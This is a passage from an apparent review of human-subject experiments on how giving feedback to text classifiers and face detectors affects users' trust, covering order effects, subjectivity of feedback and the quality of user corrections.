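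These experiments could easily have missed an effect as large as the one found in 2020. If the groups were equal in size, comparing word-level feedback with no feedback would detect such an effect about 59% of the time among the crowdworkers and 42% of the time among the students. The two comparisons would both miss it nearly one time in four.

The results showed much more clearly that people thought the classifier was getting better. The crowdworkers' estimates of its accuracy rose with each round, and the round accounted for about 17% of the variation in those estimates. People who gave no feedback also thought it was improving, although nobody had told them to expect an update.

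The crowdworkers had all read the passages in the same order, so the later passages might have made the classifier look better. With the students, the researchers used every order of the three rounds equally often. Estimated accuracy still rose between the first round and the last, but the round now accounted for only 4.5% of the variation. Honeycutt and colleagues conclude that the order did not cause the rise, but it may well have caused part of it. The effect could also have been smaller because the students knew more about computing.

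The researchers suggest that people gradually came to accept the classifier's way of reasoning. Consistent with this, the students rated the five words as more relevant in the last round than in the first. If the researchers are right, people debugging a classifier may feel, after seeing enough explanations, that their corrections are working even when nothing has changed. Similarly, nearly all the participants in the topic-model experiment thought they had improved their model.

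### Three words that counted for the wrong subject

The researchers had deliberately damaged the classifier. For three words that strongly indicated computer science ("hardware", "instruction" and "architecture"), they swapped the values for the two subjects, so that the words counted towards history.

Suppose "hardware" makes up 0.2% of the words in the computer science books and 0.01% of those in the history books. It should add about 3 to the score for computer science, but after the swap it subtracts 3. If the other words in a passage add 2, the total falls from 5 to −1, and the classifier labels the passage as history. The user would see "hardware" listed as a main reason for that label.

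Honeycutt and colleagues do not report which words people removed, so readers cannot tell whether people noticed the three words. The paper therefore misses a rare chance to measure how many known faults lay users find in a text classifier. Honeycutt and colleagues also never applied the feedback to the classifier.

A fair score would have to consider the corrected label and the edited word list together, not just count how often people removed "hardware". Someone who changed the label to computer science and left "hardware" in the list gave good feedback, because the word is relevant to computer science. Removing it would have been a reasonable objection to using it as evidence of history, but would also have discarded a useful word.

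The three words are also easier to spot than a plausible shortcut like "Reuters", because "hardware" looks like an absurd reason to label a passage as history.

### Whether subjectivity explains the difference

Honeycutt and colleagues propose that the effect of feedback depends on how subjective it is. The location of a face in a photograph is a matter of fact, so a person who moves the box around it is correcting a faulty system's mistake. But people can reasonably disagree about which five words best identify a passage, so a person who edits the list may feel that they are teaching the system to think as they do.

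In support, the researchers cite experiments in which people preferred systems they could adjust to their own judgement. In a 2018 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, for example, people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it even slightly. This is evidence that people like control, but not that subjectivity makes the difference.

The text experiments differed from the face experiments in other ways too.

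| | Face detector, 2026 | Text classifier, crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of each prediction | None beyond the box itself | Five words |
| Items reviewed | 90 | 45 |
| Average time per item, including instructions | 7 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Least feedback anyone gave | Marked photographs right or wrong | None to the classifier |
| What people could correct on items the system got right | Nothing | The list of words |

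Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control subjectivity directly, and that the explanations might account for some of the difference.

The last row of the table suggests an explanation other than subjectivity. With the face detector, people only had to make corrections when it was wrong, so the work drew their attention to its errors. With the text classifier, they could edit the words even when the predicted subject was right. If people trust a system less because they remember the errors they corrected, the effect should be weaker when they also give feedback on correct predictions, but nobody has tested this.

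The text task was partly objective too, because every passage had one correct subject and people who gave label feedback corrected objective errors. If correcting such errors lowers trust by itself, these people should have trusted the classifier less than people who gave no feedback, but the researchers found no such difference. This is only weak evidence against their hypothesis, because with only two labels, correcting one takes hardly more effort than noticing that it is wrong.

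It is also uncertain whether the effect on trust differs between faces and text. The researchers found an effect with faces in 2020 and none with text, but they did not test whether the effect was significantly larger with faces. They found no significant effect with faces in 2026 either. To test the hypothesis, they could have given everyone the same passages and asked some people to mark every person's name, which has a right answer, and others to choose the most relevant words.

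### Whether it matters when the errors come

Trust may also depend on whether people see a system's successes or its failures first. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, using a system whose answers people could inspect but not correct. According to Pesenti and colleagues' summary, people who saw the system succeed early relied on it too much and made more mistakes, while people who saw it fail early underestimated it.

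In an experiment by Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues (*In Automation We Trust*, 2020), people trained a simulated image classifier on different selections of 25 pictures. People who saw only pictures that the classifier labelled with high confidence changed fewer labels and trusted it more afterwards. This could be a problem for active learning, which shows people mainly low-confidence cases. The experiment didn't compare people who gave feedback with people who gave none, so it is better evidence that trust depends on which cases people see than that correcting objective errors can lead to distrust, which is what Honeycutt and colleagues cite it for.

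Pesenti and colleagues tested order effects in a debugging task, with 713 people in two experiments. Participants saw blurred photographs, each with one face, and a box that supposedly showed which part of the picture had led a classifier to detect the face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The classifier did not exist, and the researchers had chosen where to put the boxes.

In the experiment with a single session of 40 photographs, 60% of the boxes overall were in the right place for everyone. Between the first and second halves, the share rose from 40% to 80% for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for the third. The other experiment had two sessions with a supposed update in between. The share of correct boxes in the first session was 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on the group, and the second session was identical for everyone.

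The researchers scored each correction by how much of the true position the person's box covered. The average was about 0.76 in the single-session experiment and 0.78 in the second session of the other. These scores look less impressive next to what people would have achieved by confirming every box. In the single session, 24 boxes were right, eight covered a quarter of the true position, and eight missed it completely, so confirming everything would have scored

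$$\frac{24\times 1+8\times 0.25+8\times 0}{40}=0.65$$

People raised the average for the wrong boxes from 0.125 to 0.69, a large improvement given the blur and the time limit. But they also moved some boxes that were already right, which lowered the average for the right boxes from 1 to 0.80, and to 0.67 on difficult photographs. The same people can therefore repair most of a system's errors and also introduce new ones.

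The order of the errors made little difference. In the single session, people who saw most of the errors early were slightly less likely to follow wrong boxes on difficult photographs. Their boxes overlapped with the wrong ones by 19% on average, compared with 24% in the other two groups. Between sessions, the order had no significant effect on how much people agreed with the classifier. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed. The order also had small effects on the quality of the corrections, but these were inconsistent and may be noise.

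Ratings of accuracy and trust were almost identical across the groups, at 3.1 out of 7 in the single session and about 3.4 after the second session of the other experiment. This agrees with the 2020 experiment, in which trust did not depend on whether accuracy rose or fell. But the ratings cannot show whether correcting boxes lowers trust, because everyone who gave them had corrected boxes. The low ratings are not evidence that it does, since 40% of the boxes were wrong. It is also unclear whether the results apply to text, where people judge words and usually have more than six seconds.

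### Why feedback raised trust in the email classifier

Feedback raised trust in the weak email classifier but lowered it in the face detector. The quality of the systems does not explain this difference, since the classifier got 75% of its emails right in the session and the detector got 80% of its photographs right. The comparison groups were also similar. People in both judged every item but believed their answers would go only to the researchers.

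The experiments differed more in what they asked about trust, and when.

| System | Question about trust | When people answered | Effect of feedback on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak email classifier | Would you trust it to sort your boss's emails? | Before a promised update | Higher |
| Strong email classifier | The same | Before a promised update | Lower for word-level feedback without explanations |
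| Face detector, 2020 | Is it reliable, competent and easy to follow? | After two supposed updates | Lower |
| Text classifier, 2026 | The same as for the face detector | After two supposed updates | Not significant |

The question about the boss's emails was about future use, and people who had given feedback had reason to expect a better classifier by then. The statements about the face detector were about the system as it was at the time. Someone could consistently believe that a classifier is poor now and will be trustworthy once it has learned from their corrections.

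One doubtful result from Smith-Renner and colleagues would fit this. Word-level feedback lowered ratings of the weak classifier's current ability to tell the two sports apart.

The promise of an update would also help explain why feedback did not raise trust in the strong classifier, which had little room to improve. It does not explain why asking people for words without showing them an explanation lowered trust in that classifier.

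Disappointment over unmet expectations is less likely to explain the lower trust in the face detector. People who corrected boxes trusted it less even when its accuracy rose to 90% as the researchers had led them to expect.

The experiments also differed in which outputs people gave feedback on. In the email experiments, people who gave feedback did so for every email, and the classifier had been right about most of them. People who corrected the face detector worked only on its mistakes.
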